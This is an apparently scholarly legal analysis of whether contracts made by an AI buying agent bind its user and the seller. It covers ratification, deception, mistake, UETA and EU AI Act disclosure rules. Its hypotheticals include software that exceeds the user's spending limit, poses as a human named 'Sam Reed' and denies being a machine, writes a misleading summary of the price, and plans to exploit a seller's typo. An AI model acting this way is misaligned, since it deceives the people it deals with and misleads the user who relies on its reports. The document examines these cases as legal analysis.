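Ratification ordinarily also releases a human agent from the principal's claim for overspending. The software never owed Maya a legal duty, and the developer was not her agent, so adopting the purchase shouldn't by itself waive any claim she has against the developer.

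Accepting compensation from the developer shouldn't count as adopting the purchase either. DeMott discusses *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund for clients cheated by their lawyers. The court would not treat this as a clear ratification, because nothing in the fund's paperwork indicated that taking the money would ratify the settlement. Maya could likewise accept a $3,500 credit from the developer and still reject the purchase, as long as she gave back the van.

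### When the seller never knew there was a principal

Common-law countries disagree about version C. The leading English decision, the House of Lords' *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v Durant* (1901), arose from facts much like Maya's. According to *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989), the company Keighley, Maxsted told its agent Roberts to buy wheat at a specified price. Roberts couldn't get any at that price, so he paid Durant more, buying in his own name and without mentioning the company. The company approved the purchase and told him to arrange delivery. Then the price of wheat fell and the buyers called off the deal. Durant resold the wheat at a loss and sued the company.

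The Court of Appeal sided with Durant, reasoning that approval after the event is equivalent to a command before it. All eight judges in the House of Lords disagreed, and Durant recovered nothing from the company. Robertson thought that a person can ratify a contract only if he already appeared to be a party to it. Brampton feared that merchants would otherwise need "the doubtful science of thought-reading" to know whom they were dealing with. Macnaghten held that undisclosed intentions can't create civil obligations. According to legalguide.ie, the English judge George Leggatt quoted this principle with approval in 2016.

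Most American courts followed the English rule. Rochvarg cites decisions from about forty states that did, and only a handful against it. The current Restatement abandoned the rule. Under section 4.03, Maya can ratify if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent" on her behalf. If Sam were a real person, he would meet that test even though he hid that he was acting for her. DeMott explains that the drafters wanted a hidden principal to be free to choose whether to ratify. She argues that ratification surprises the seller no more than an authorized deal for a hidden principal would. But a state court with an older precedent may still refuse to let Maya ratify.

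The English rule fits software badly. Nobody has to guess Sam Reed's intentions, because Maya's written prompt shows whom the software was buying for before it contacted Ortiz. Durant also still had a claim against Roberts, whereas on the agency analogy Ortiz has none against Sam Reed. If Maya can't ratify, the rule may leave Ortiz without a buyer.

The remaining objection, that Ortiz never agreed to deal with Maya, has less force when he is the one trying to hold her to the sale. Rochvarg points out that *Keighley* was about a principal's liability, although lawyers have since used it to deny principals their rights as well. A court could separate the two and let Ortiz rely on Maya's approval to enforce the sale without letting her enforce it against him. An English court could also find that Maya made a new contract with Ortiz by keeping a van whose price she knew, but he would have to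 prove that they had both agreed to it.

### Ratifying what software did

Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, so Maya may not be able to ratify anything the software did. In *Kristensen*, a marketing firm sent unlawful text messages that led to payday lenders' websites. The firm had never heard of the lenders, and the Ninth Circuit held that they couldn't ratify its act because it neither was nor claimed to be their agent.

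In version B, the software claims to be acting for a client, which comes close to "purported to act as an agent". It makes no such claim in version A, where it writes as Maya, or in version C, where it says it is buying for itself, so a court would have to find that it "acted" as an agent. But a court that reasons by analogy with a human agent has already put that objection aside. It would be strange for that court to hold that software can exceed its authority as an agent does, but refuse to let the user approve the excess.

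On the tool approach, the message accepting $21,500 was Maya's own, so it binds her without ratification. DeMott herself now takes this approach to AI agents. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews a new article in which DeMott calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". The English law firm Cripps reasons the same way in *Artificial acceptance*, telling users that they must accept the risk of a tool with some autonomy. On this approach, what Maya does afterward affects only whether she has lost a chance to undo the contract.

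No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied ratification to an AI agent. Frankfurt Kurnit predicted in June 2026 that the doctrine would be relevant, but cited no case that had used it. Patel (2026) considers it under Indian law in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, using an invented example in which an AI buys shares without permission and its user knowingly takes the benefit. Patel worries that businesses would not know whether they had a contract until the user decided whether to ratify it.

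Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered to bet 100,000 yuan that it was right. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that such promises do not express legal intent. The ruling did not concern a user who had adopted the AI's promise.

### From the first notification to the complaint

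Suppose that a court applies ratification by analogy to version B, and that this is what happened:

- Monday: the software agrees to $21,500 and sends Maya a notification, which she doesn't open.
- Wednesday: a charge of $21,500 appears on her online card statement.
- Friday: Ortiz delivers the van.
- The following week: she drives it to work every day.
- The Friday after that: she complains that she never agreed to pay more than $18,000.

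On Monday she has done nothing and knows nothing, so she has not ratified.

Wednesday's charge matters only if Maya looks at it and learns the price. Even then, DeMott explains, a principal who stays silent after learning the facts has not yet shown consent. Silence can become approval with time, especially if earlier dealings between the two sides give the seller reason to expect a prompt objection. American courts have long been more willing to infer approval when an existing agent exceeded its authority than when a stranger acted. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* uses fifteen Supreme Court cases to trace how silence came to bind principals who had not personally agreed. Maya can reasonably take a day or two to find out what happened, but she can't ignore the charge for a month, because she sent the software to buy a van.

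Taking delivery on Friday is weak evidence that she approves the deal if she has not seen the price, because she asked for a van and has no reason to turn one away. If she has seen the price, accepting the keys looks much more like approval, though she might take them just to move the van off the street.

If she knew the price, she almost certainly ratified the deal by commuting in the van for a week, because people do not drive a van to work every day while they decide whether to return it. She probably ratified it on her first ordinary trip after learning the price.

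If she never looked, she spent the week driving a van she thought had cost no more than $18,000, so she has not adopted the higher price. But she can't stay ignorant for long, because many states tax used-vehicle sales and she will often have to state the price when she registers the van.

Her complaint comes too late if she knew the price while she was using the van. If she found out only that morning, it comes in time, provided she is willing to return the van. She cannot keep the van and demand $3,500 back, because section 4.07 does not allow partial ratification. If she keeps commuting in it while she argues, a court could find that she ratified the purchase despite her complaint.

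### Unread logs, default approvals and the AI's own summary

AI agents produce many records that users could read but don't. An unread log does not give Maya actual knowledge of the price, although a court may infer from other evidence that she knew it. A court also should not treat all the information the software had as known to her, because the knowledge requirement would protect nobody if users were deemed to know everything about an unauthorized purchase as soon as the software made it.

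Deliberate ignorance may not prevent ratification. In *Henderson*, USA Funds owned student loans and used a loan servicer, which hired debt collectors. A borrower claimed that the collectors had unlawfully called her with automatic dialers on a number she had never given them. USA Funds had access to daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors, and its audits had found "improper collection practices", yet it kept accepting the money the collectors brought in. By two votes to one, the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find ratification even if USA Funds did not know about the unlawful calls, as long as it knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and accepted the benefits without investigating.

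Jay Bybee dissented. He pointed out that USA Funds had reported problems to the servicer and asked it to correct them, and he thought the majority was really imposing "strict liability". According to Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit*, the majority amended its opinion when the court refused a rehearing, but the panel remained divided.

But the warning has to be specific. In *Kristensen*, one company had hired the marketing firm and knew that it advertised by text message. The Ninth Circuit held that knowing about such a common practice was not a "red flag" that the firm was breaking the law.

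An unopened notification headed "Purchase complete" gives Maya little warning, because she would expect the same message if everything had gone well. But if she sees "Purchase exceeded your budget" and swipes it away, she can't rely on not knowing the exact figure. The same may be true if the software has overspent several times before. The Restatement gives the example of a principal who knows that his agent has bought a chandelier taken from an old building. He approves the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

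Deliberate ignorance makes up for a user's missing knowledge, but the user must still show approval. If Maya swipes away the warning and the van never arrives, she has done very little to show it. Ortiz's case becomes strong if Maya swipes away the warning and then drives the van to work.

A jury might not hear the rule on deliberate ignorance. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Under that wording, Maya would not have ratified the deal if she had dismissed the warning without reading the price. The instruction cites cases from 1963 and 1974, while the *Henderson* majority relied on the current Restatement. Ortiz's lawyer should therefore ask the judge to add the rule.

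Some apps could treat a purchase as approved unless the user objects within, say, 24 hours. This isn't ratification if Maya never saw the purchase. DeMott explains that the law accepts very general consent when a principal gives an agent authority in advance, but requires specific and informed consent afterward. So a clause in which Maya "ratifies all purchases" can't ratify a deal the software hasn't made yet. It might instead give the software actual authority to exceed her limit if she doesn't object in time. That would depend on how clearly the app explained the clause when she agreed to it and whether she later gave a stricter instruction.

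Now suppose Maya reads a summary that the AI wrote. If the summary gives the price as $21,500, she knows the price, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. If it mistakenly gives the price as $17,900, she doesn't know the true price and has no reason to check, so using the van would not ratify the higher price until she learned of the mistake. A summary that reads only "Great news, I got you the van!" is harder to classify. Most people would want to know what they had paid for a vehicle, but Maya had set a limit and could assume that the software had kept to it.

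This is hard on Ortiz, because Maya's own software misled her and he had no way to correct it. The knowledge requirement has the same effect with human agents, who sometimes lie to their principals about what they have done. Maya can lose the protection of that requirement if Ortiz gives her a clue. If he writes, "Hope you like the van, I know it was more than you wanted to spend," and she keeps driving it without asking what he means, she has taken the risk that the summary was wrong.

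To prove any of this, Ortiz needs to know what Maya saw and when. FBT Gibbons recommends that transaction logs record the user's instructions separately from the system's own inferences, and the terms the merchant showed separately from those the agent accepted. For ratification, a log would also have to show which messages the user opened, because a record that the provider sent a notification proves only that she could have read it.

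### Whether Ortiz can back out first

If the software had no authority of any kind, Maya can't hold Ortiz to the sale until she ratifies it. Suppose that on Thursday, the day before delivery, Ortiz discovers that Sam Reed is a program. He writes, "I don't sell to bots. The deal is off," and returns the money. Under section 4.05, a seller who shows that he intends to withdraw ends the principal's power to ratify, so Maya can no longer ratify the purchase.

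Ortiz can withdraw for any reason, whether because of the discovery or because someone else has offered him $23,000. He has to make his intention clear, and asking "Are you a bot?" does not do that. In version C, he can withdraw on the same terms if the court follows the current Restatement.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. Maya can look for a better van before deciding whether to take this one, while Ortiz may be turning other buyers away because he thinks he has sold it. His right to withdraw is also an option, but it is worth less because she can end it by ratifying without telling him. If she tapped "approve" in the app on Wednesday night, his withdrawal on Thursday came too late. The provider's timestamp makes it harder for her to invent an earlier approval after learning that he wants to back out.

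Other countries have different rules on withdrawal. English law does not let Ortiz withdraw in version B, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal, before he withdrew. Dutch law would not let him withdraw merely to take a better offer. German law lets him demand an answer from Maya and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. An American seller can get much the same result by writing that the deal is off unless the client confirms it by Friday.

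Ortiz can't use this way out if the contract already binds him. In version A, Maya's account probably gave the software apparent authority, so he was bound as soon as it accepted his price. Under the tool approach, he was bound at that moment in all three versions. If he is already bound, he needs a ground for undoing the contract, such as having been deceived about whom or what he was dealing with.

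## When either side can undo the contract: deception and mistake

Suppose Ortiz is already bound at $21,500 when he finds out software wrote the messages. He can still get out of the contract if Maya's side deceived him into agreeing, because deception usually makes a contract voidable, which means it stands until the deceived party chooses to undo it. Maya may want to get out too, since her software went $3,500 over her limit, but she would have to argue mistake.

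### What Ortiz has to prove

American courts usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). Section 159 defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that does not match the facts. Section 164 makes the contract voidable if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced Ortiz to agree and he was justified in relying on it.

Under Section 162, a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it intends it to win the other side's agreement and either knows it is false or lacks the confidence or basis he claims for it. It is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or if the person making it knows it will probably persuade this particular listener. Either is enough, so Ortiz can undo the sale over an innocent but material falsehood without having to prove that a program intended to trick him.

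Under section 163, some lies prevent a contract from arising at all, such as telling someone that the deed he is signing is a receipt. Ortiz knew that he was selling a van and for how much, so his contract is at most voidable.

If he undoes the contract, he returns the money and takes back the van. He has to decide within a reasonable time after learning the truth, and he will be too late if Maya has already sold the van to an innocent buyer. As the House of Lords explained in *Cundy v. Lindsay* (1878), which McKendrick excerpts, a buyer whose contract can be undone for fraud can still pass good title until it is undone.

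### Silence, a false name and a false answer

Section 161 treats silence alone as an assertion in only four situations, one of which comes close to Ortiz's. It would apply only if Maya knew that speaking up would correct his mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and if fair dealing required her to speak. The basic assumptions of a van sale are that the van exists and that the seller owns it. It is hard to see the belief that a human typed the messages as equally basic, so unless a statute requires disclosure, Ortiz probably can't undo the sale just because nobody mentioned the AI.

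However, the software may have said more than it needed to. If it wrote, "My back is killing me after a week in the old van," it implied that it has a human body. Under another part of section 161, someone who knows that an earlier statement has given a false impression must correct it. Section 160 also treats active concealment as an assertion if the conduct was intended or likely to keep the other side from learning the truth. A developer that adds typing delays and spelling mistakes so that sellers won't suspect a machine meets that test, but delays that only keep the software from flooding people with messages probably do not.

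The name "Sam Reed" is a false assertion, and a seller who reads a first name and a surname will also assume that they belong to a human. But Ortiz can undo the contract over the false name only if it mattered to his decision to sell. If he hands over the keys after a bank transfer has cleared, he would have sold to anyone. The name matters a great deal if he lets the buyer take the van and pay in a month, because he may have looked Sam up before trusting him.

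In *Cundy*, a swindler called Blenkarn signed his letters to look as if they came from Blenkiron & Co., a real and respectable firm. The House of Lords held that the sellers had meant to deal only with that firm and had no contract with Blenkarn, so the innocent buyer who bought the goods from him had to pay the sellers for them. Software that makes up the name "Sam Reed" is closer to the invented Hallam & Co. in *King's Norton*, where the contract was valid until the seller undid it. American sales law gives more protection to the later buyer, who can get good title under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code even if the original seller was deceived about the first buyer's identity.

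Ortiz's case for undoing the contract is strongest if he asks, "Is this a real person?" and the software answers, "Ha, yes, just a slow typist." The answer is plainly an assertion, it is false, and his question shows that he cared. His reliance is easy to justify, since nobody can reliably tell from a few text messages whether a machine wrote them, and asking is about the only precaution he has. A seller who doesn't take that precaution has a weaker claim each year, as more people learn that buyers use AI agents.

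An evasive answer is harder to classify. The reply "What a question! Does Friday work?" contains no assertion, but a court could call it concealment if Maya or the developer had instructed the software to change the subject.

Even if Maya never told the software to lie, the tool approach treats the lie as part of her own message, and the agency analogy makes her responsible for what her agent says to get the deal. If a court instead blamed the lie on someone outside the contract, section 164 would still let Ortiz undo the sale unless Maya had paid or otherwise relied on it in good faith, with no reason to know of the lie.

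### Sellers who would have refused the real buyer

The closest decided cases involve people who concealed their identity by acting through someone else because the other side would have refused to deal with them. In *Said v. Butt* (1920), which legalguide.ie summarizes, a theater had twice refused to sell Said a ticket. He sent a friend to buy one for the first night of a play, but Butt, the managing director, had Said turned away at the door. The English judge Henry McCardie held that Said had no contract with the theater, because a first night was a special event for which the management chose its audience, so it mattered who held the ticket.

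In *Dyster v. Randall* (1926), by contrast, the court enforced the sale. Dyster knew that Randall would never sell him a certain piece of land, so he had an agent buy it without mentioning him. The judge held that "mere non-disclosure" of the real buyer is not misrepresentation, even if the buyer knows that disclosure would end the deal. He made an exception for contracts in which "some personal consideration" is a material ingredient, and explained *Said v. Butt* on that basis. The Calcutta High Court quotes his reasons at length in *Gostho Behari Sirkar vs Surs' Estates Ltd* (1960).

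The Calcutta case resembles version B. A firm of solicitors wrote that "one of our clients" would buy a building for 130,000 rupees. When the sellers learned the client's name, they refused to sell to him and agreed the same day to sell to his trade rival. The Calcutta High Court held that they had already made a contract and that disliking the buyer did not release them from it. India's rule for version C is more favorable to sellers. Under section 231 of the Indian Contract Act, if a hidden principal comes forward before the contract is completed, the other side may refuse to perform by showing that it would not have dealt with him.

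The leading American opinion is Benjamin Cardozo's in *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1914). Kelly suspected that Barber, a competitor, would not quote it a price for paving blocks, so it had a man named Booth order them in his own name. The blocks were defective. Barber kept the money and argued that it would never have sold to Kelly. Cardozo held Barber to the contract because Booth had told no lie and "was not asked anything". Cardozo added that the contract may be voidable if an agent denies his agency when questioned, but he left open whether such a lie is always important enough to undo a contract that both sides have performed.

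Timing may matter even without a lie. Another opinion in the same litigation, also titled *Kelly Asphalt Block Co v Barber Asphalt Paving Co*, suggested that Barber could have refused to perform if it had learned the truth in time, but could not escape liability after delivering the blocks. Cardozo, by contrast, saw no ground for undoing the contract without fraud.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kaufmann v. Sydeman* (1925) involved an actual lie. Kaufmann wanted some surplus government cloth, but the sellers refused him because they had promised his former business associate that they would sell that cloth for sheeting to no one else. Kaufmann then recruited Simmons, a raincoat maker on friendly terms with the sellers, who told them he was buying for himself. When some of the cloth proved defective, the sellers argued that they had never contracted with Kaufmann. The court reasoned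 that they had no contract with him if they had meant their refusal and would have turned Simmons away had they known he was buying for Kaufmann. But if they no longer cared who was buying by then, the lie had not harmed them and the contract was valid. The trial judge had not settled which was true, so the court ordered a new trial.

Section 6.11(4) of the agency Restatement turns these cases into a rule. The other side can undo the contract if the agent falsely said that he was not acting for anyone, and either he or the principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal.

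Version C meets the first condition, because "Sam Reed" said he was buying for himself. It usually fails the second. Ortiz has nothing against Maya and would have sold her the van. If she had once failed to turn up for a sale and he had told her never to contact him again, section 6.11(4) would apply, but her use of software would be irrelevant.

Cardozo's reasoning is also hard to apply to version C. He upheld the contract because Barber got "the precise person with whom it intended to contract", Booth, and he warned that there is no contract if one of the supposed parties is missing. If a court treats Sam Reed as a separate buyer, that buyer is missing. Cardozo's warning, taken literally, would then make the sale void, so Ortiz could not enforce it even if he wanted to. A court can avoid that result by treating Sam Reed as Maya's alias.

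### Whether the machine is a fact that matters

All these cases are about who the other party was. A hidden AI raises a different issue, how that person bargained. In version A, Ortiz gets exactly the buyer he thought he had.

For an ordinary van sale, that points toward upholding the contract. Ortiz receives the same money from the same buyer whether or not the buyer typed the messages. Randall had to convey land to a man he was determined not to sell to, which is a bigger imposition than selling to someone who used a program. The law also lets buyers use skilled negotiators without disclosing their skill.

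Ortiz answers that he lost something in the bargaining. He chatted with "Sam" as he would with anyone, and let slip that he had to sell before his rent was due on Friday. He might have been more guarded with a program that could analyze every word and negotiate with twenty other sellers at once. The complaint is fair, but complaints like it usually suggest that the seller would have bargained harder, and only rarely that he would have refused to sell. Ortiz's complaint is also weak on these facts, because the software paid more than its user wanted. A seller who got a high price will struggle to show that the disguise harmed him, and a judge may suspect that he changed his mind because he got a better offer.

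So silence should not undo the van sale. A false answer to a direct question might, because Ortiz made it clear that the point mattered to him and the software answered anyway. He would still have to show that he meant it, as the sellers in *Kaufmann* did. An advertisement saying "No bots, I only sell to people" would be good evidence, as would a message turning away an earlier buyer who admitted to using an AI agent.

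Contracts for personal services are different because the customer is paying for a person's attention. Suppose that someone hires "Sam Reed" to tutor her son or to listen to her troubles for an hour a week, and software does the work. She could undo the contract even though she never thought to ask whether Sam was human, because having a person do the work was part of what she bought, as the audience was part of a first night. She may also have a simpler claim that she did not get what she paid for. But if a human tutor only uses software to agree on the fee and the timetable, and teaches the lessons himself, the case is like that of the van.

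Bargaining that appeals to sympathy falls in between. If "Sam" falsely says that he has lost his job and needs a van to find work, and Ortiz takes $2,000 off, the story is a material misrepresentation whether a person or software wrote it. But if Maya really has lost her job and the software says so in her name, Ortiz has given the discount to someone who needs it. Some sellers would still feel cheated because no person had asked them for it, but I would not expect a court to undo a sale on that ground alone, since the facts that moved Ortiz were true.

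### When Maya wants to escape the price

Maya says she never wanted to pay $21,500. Section 153 of the contracts Restatement lets her undo the contract for her own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption, makes the exchange materially worse for her, and is not a risk she bears. Ortiz must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

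She believed her software would stay under $18,000. Ortiz will argue that this was a failed prediction about a tool, and courts do not treat bad predictions as mistakes. She can reply that she was wrong about an existing fact, how the software worked. But a court may still say that anyone who lets software negotiate alone knows they can't foresee everything it will do, and so accepts the risk.

She fails on the last condition anyway. The van was plausibly worth $21,500, so Ortiz had no reason to suspect a mistake, and an extra $3,500 doesn't make a sale unconscionable. If the software had offered $215,000, he would have known something was wrong, and he could not hold her to the contract.

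### *Quoine v. B2C2*

Judging what the other side knew is harder when the other side is also a machine. The main decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made most of the trading offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer get outside prices, and the exchange began to run out of offers.

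Maxime Boonen, director of the trading firm B2C2, had written software that needed at least one price to work from. In case the market was empty, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, a cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

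Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake about a term of a contract makes the contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. The contract can also be voidable if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them.

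The judges decided, by four to one, to examine the programmer's state of mind. Boonen's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they could infer what he had in mind from the trades. They asked whether he wrote the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept its price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also counted anything he learned before the trades, so that nobody could discover an error and leave the program running. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. He had not foreseen the chain of failures, so the trades stood.

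The majority also held that the customers' mistake was not the kind that undoes a contract. The customers had assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was an assumption about the circumstances, not a term of the contract. The judges relied on *Smith v. Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. A buyer's false belief about the goods does not undo a sale, even if the seller notices it and stays silent.

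This distinction works against both Maya and Ortiz. Her belief that the software would stay within its limit resembles the customers' belief that the exchange would work. His belief that he was writing to a human is also about the circumstances, so under this reasoning a buyer could stay silent and let him go on believing it.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have understood. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which showed him that any trader who saw the trades would recognize an error at once. He reasoned that people who use computers do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He would have made the contracts voidable rather than void, so that a court could protect an innocent person who had since bought the bitcoin.

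### Software whose outputs nobody foresaw

When Ortiz is the human seller and Maya's software makes a mistake, a court can simply ask what Ortiz knew. If Ortiz makes the mistake, the problem in *Quoine* returns. Suppose he means to write $21,500 but types $2,150, and Maya's software accepts four seconds later. A court would have to decide whether her side knew about the mistake.

The developer's programmers had never heard of Ortiz. But the majority in *Quoine* required only knowledge of a type of mistake, so a developer that trained its software to exploit mistyped prices might have known enough. It is less clear why the developer's knowledge should count against Maya. Boonen, the programmer in *Quoine*, was also a director of the firm that made the trades, while Maya only subscribes to a product.

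Her own knowledge also counts, because the Singapore Court of Appeal included the person running the program among those whose knowledge matters. If she wrote, "Look for sellers who have left off a zero," Ortiz should win, but if she only asked for a cheap van, she didn't know about the mistake.

The software's own records may include a line such as "Price is probably a typo; accept before he corrects it." If a human buyer had written that in an email, it would decide the case. Under the programmer test it might be irrelevant, because neither the programmer nor the user ever had the thought. The majority did not have to address this, since its reasoning was expressly about deterministic programs, and the trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". Under the rule that UNCITRAL considered and dropped, a court would have assessed a user's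 state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which she deployed it.

Mance's test suits this kind of software better, because a court can apply it without having to identify anyone's state of mind. The objection is that traders on an automated exchange want to know that a completed trade is final, and a judge who reviews it later with full knowledge may undermine that certainty. This concern is much weaker in a private van sale. American law is already close to Mance's position, because under section 153 it matters whether the other side had "reason to know" of the mistake. A court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have realized with the software's information, and any reasonable buyer would have noticed that Ortiz had dropped nine-tenths of his price.

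### Rules written for automated errors

Ortiz may not need the law of mistake for his missing zero. Under Section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the error if the software gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. Once he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return whatever he received, and he must not have used or benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this protection.

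Section 10 does not require Ortiz to have known that he was dealing with software, so a hidden AI gives him a right that he would not have had against a human buyer. He may lose that right without realizing he has it, for instance by spending the $2,150. His claim could also fail if Maya's software asked him, "Just to confirm, $2,150?" before accepting, much as a website shows a confirmation screen.

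Maya can't use the same rule to escape the $21,500, because it covers errors by individuals and her software made that error. The rule also wouldn't help her if she had typed $81,000 into her prompt instead of $18,000, because she would have made that error in dealing with her own electronic agent, and the rule only covers errors made in dealing with someone else's.

The optional Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law was written for users like Maya. Where enacted, it would stop Ortiz from relying on an action her software took if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not. According to UNCITRAL, the rule covers surprising results from software that works as designed, as well as programming errors and outside interference. It does not cover a person's own typing errors.

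Maya might meet the first condition. UNCITRAL describes an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract, or to accept it only on fundamentally different terms. What the developer told her also matters, so a clear warning that the software sometimes exceeds budgets would count against her. She fails the second condition, because a seller who receives a plausible offer has no reason to think it surprised the buyer. If the offer were $215,000, she would meet both conditions.

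The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover dealings between consumers and businesses in either direction, as well as the supplier's liability to third parties. Once enacted, they could apply if Maya bought from a dealer, but they would not cover a private sale by Ortiz.

### When the AI's records count as the user's knowledge

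Several of these rules depend on what Maya knew, but much of what her side learned may exist only in the software's records. Section 5.03 of the agency Restatement covers this problem for human agents. If an agent knows or has reason to know a fact material to his duties, the law treats the principal as having notice of it in her dealings with the other side. This prevents her from avoiding notice by dealing through an agent.

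The same reason applies to software. Suppose Ortiz writes, "The gearbox slips when it's cold," and the software never passes this on. Maya should not be able to undo the sale by claiming that he hid the fault, because he told the only negotiator she gave him. The tool approach gives much the same result, because under section 15 of UETA a message can be received even if no individual is aware of it.

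The analogy needs limits, because a language model may have absorbed thousands of complaints about that model of van during training, and a literal reading of section 5.03 would treat Maya as knowing them all. It makes more sense to count only what the software received or looked up while working on her purchase. Facts it learned in another customer's negotiation should not count either. Section 5.03 makes an exception for facts that an agent has a duty to someone else to keep confidential, and a developer will usually have promised privacy to the other customer.

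Knowledge imputed in this way should not count toward ratification, which requires the user to have really chosen the deal.

Section 5.03 could also help Ortiz prove deception. If he told the software that he would not sell to a machine, Maya had notice that the point mattered to him, even if she never read the conversation. He then has at least a good argument that a false answer was material under section 162. This notice does not make her a fraudster, because fraud depends on what a person actually knew and intended.

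### How the disguise weakens Maya's own defense

Maya's best argument for escaping a bad price is that Ortiz should have realized something had gone wrong, but hiding the AI weakens that argument. Suppose he asks $22,000 for the van and the software offers $27,000. If the messages came from an account marked as an AI agent, an offer above the asking price would look like a malfunction, and a fair-minded seller would ask about it. The same offer from "Sam Reed" could come from a man who badly wants the van and fears losing it to another buyer.

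Article 8 would help Maya even less. Ortiz would have to know, or have reason to know, that she did not expect the action. In version A he thinks she typed the offer herself, and people ordinarily expect their own messages. In version C he has never heard of her. Version B is the only one in which he might wonder whether the client knows what Sam is offering.

Some errors are obvious no matter who seems to have made them. People also add extra zeros by mistake, so Ortiz could not enforce an offer of $215,000 from Maya, Sam Reed or a labeled AI agent. Hiding that the agent is an AI matters most when an error is large but believable, or when the agent behaves in a strange way that people associate with machines, such as raising its own bid when nobody has asked for more.

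Concealment can also count against the user when a court weighs fairness. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that a mistaken party's carelessness is relevant to whether equity will help, and under the Restatement of Contracts a judge may assign the risk of a mistake to one side where that is reasonable. If a user sent out software under a human name and then asks to be excused because the seller failed to spot a software error, she is asking him to bear the consequences of a disguise that she or her developer chose.

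## Laws that require an AI to be disclosed, and what a breach does to the contract

At common law, Ortiz probably can't undo the sale merely because nobody told him software was writing the messages. A statute that required disclosure might improve his position. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws, but most were designed for companies whose chatbots deal with customers, and they fit a private buyer's AI agent badly. The main ones also have no rule on what happens to a contract made in breach of them.

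### The European duty falls on the developer

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the van sale, the provider is the developer.

The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that summer, postponed other parts of the Act. Within Article 50, it allowed extra time only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

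The guidelines don't bind courts, but they deal expressly with AI agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. The European Commission wants such an agent to disclose both its "artificial nature" and the person it is acting for. The second requirement goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which concerns only the AI. If courts accept it, Maya's software would have to reveal all three facts hidden from Ortiz, including her name. Under the wording of the Article alone, "I'm an AI buying for a client" would be enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

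Suppose the van is in Munich and the developer sells its software in Germany. If the software never discloses that it is an AI, the developer is in breach in all three versions. The developer can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the software would write to Ortiz, because a provider that can't predict whom its agent will meet must build it to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. Neither a line in the developer's terms of service nor a vague description such as "Maya's assistant" counts as disclosure. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, though the software must also disclose that it is an AI if Ortiz asks. The Act makes an exception where the AI is obvious, but the European Commission would limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt, so it doesn't cover "Sam Reed".

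Maya has no duty under Article 50(1), which applies to providers, not to people who use their systems. The Act also exempts individuals from users' duties when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A courier company that used the same product to buy ten vans would also owe Ortiz no disclosure under this article, unless it had built the software itself or modified it and put its own name on it.

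A hobbyist who writes her own AI agent could be worse off than Maya. The guidelines treat an organization that builds a system for its own use as a provider, and the personal exemption covers only users' duties. On a literal reading, she would have to program the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

If Maya properly reviewed each message and sent it herself, nobody would have to disclose the AI, because Ortiz would be dealing with her. Being able to step in is not enough. The duty also protects only natural persons, so it does not apply if Ortiz uses an AI agent too and the two agents settle everything without their messages reaching a person.

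The case is harder if the developer built in a disclosure and Maya wrote a prompt that suppressed it. The developer may have complied with Article 50(1), which imposes no duty on Maya. But her prompt would be strong evidence for Ortiz if he accused her of fraud.

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach, including Ortiz, can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority can fine the developer, but Article 50 doesn't give Ortiz any of the money or determine whether he has sold his van.

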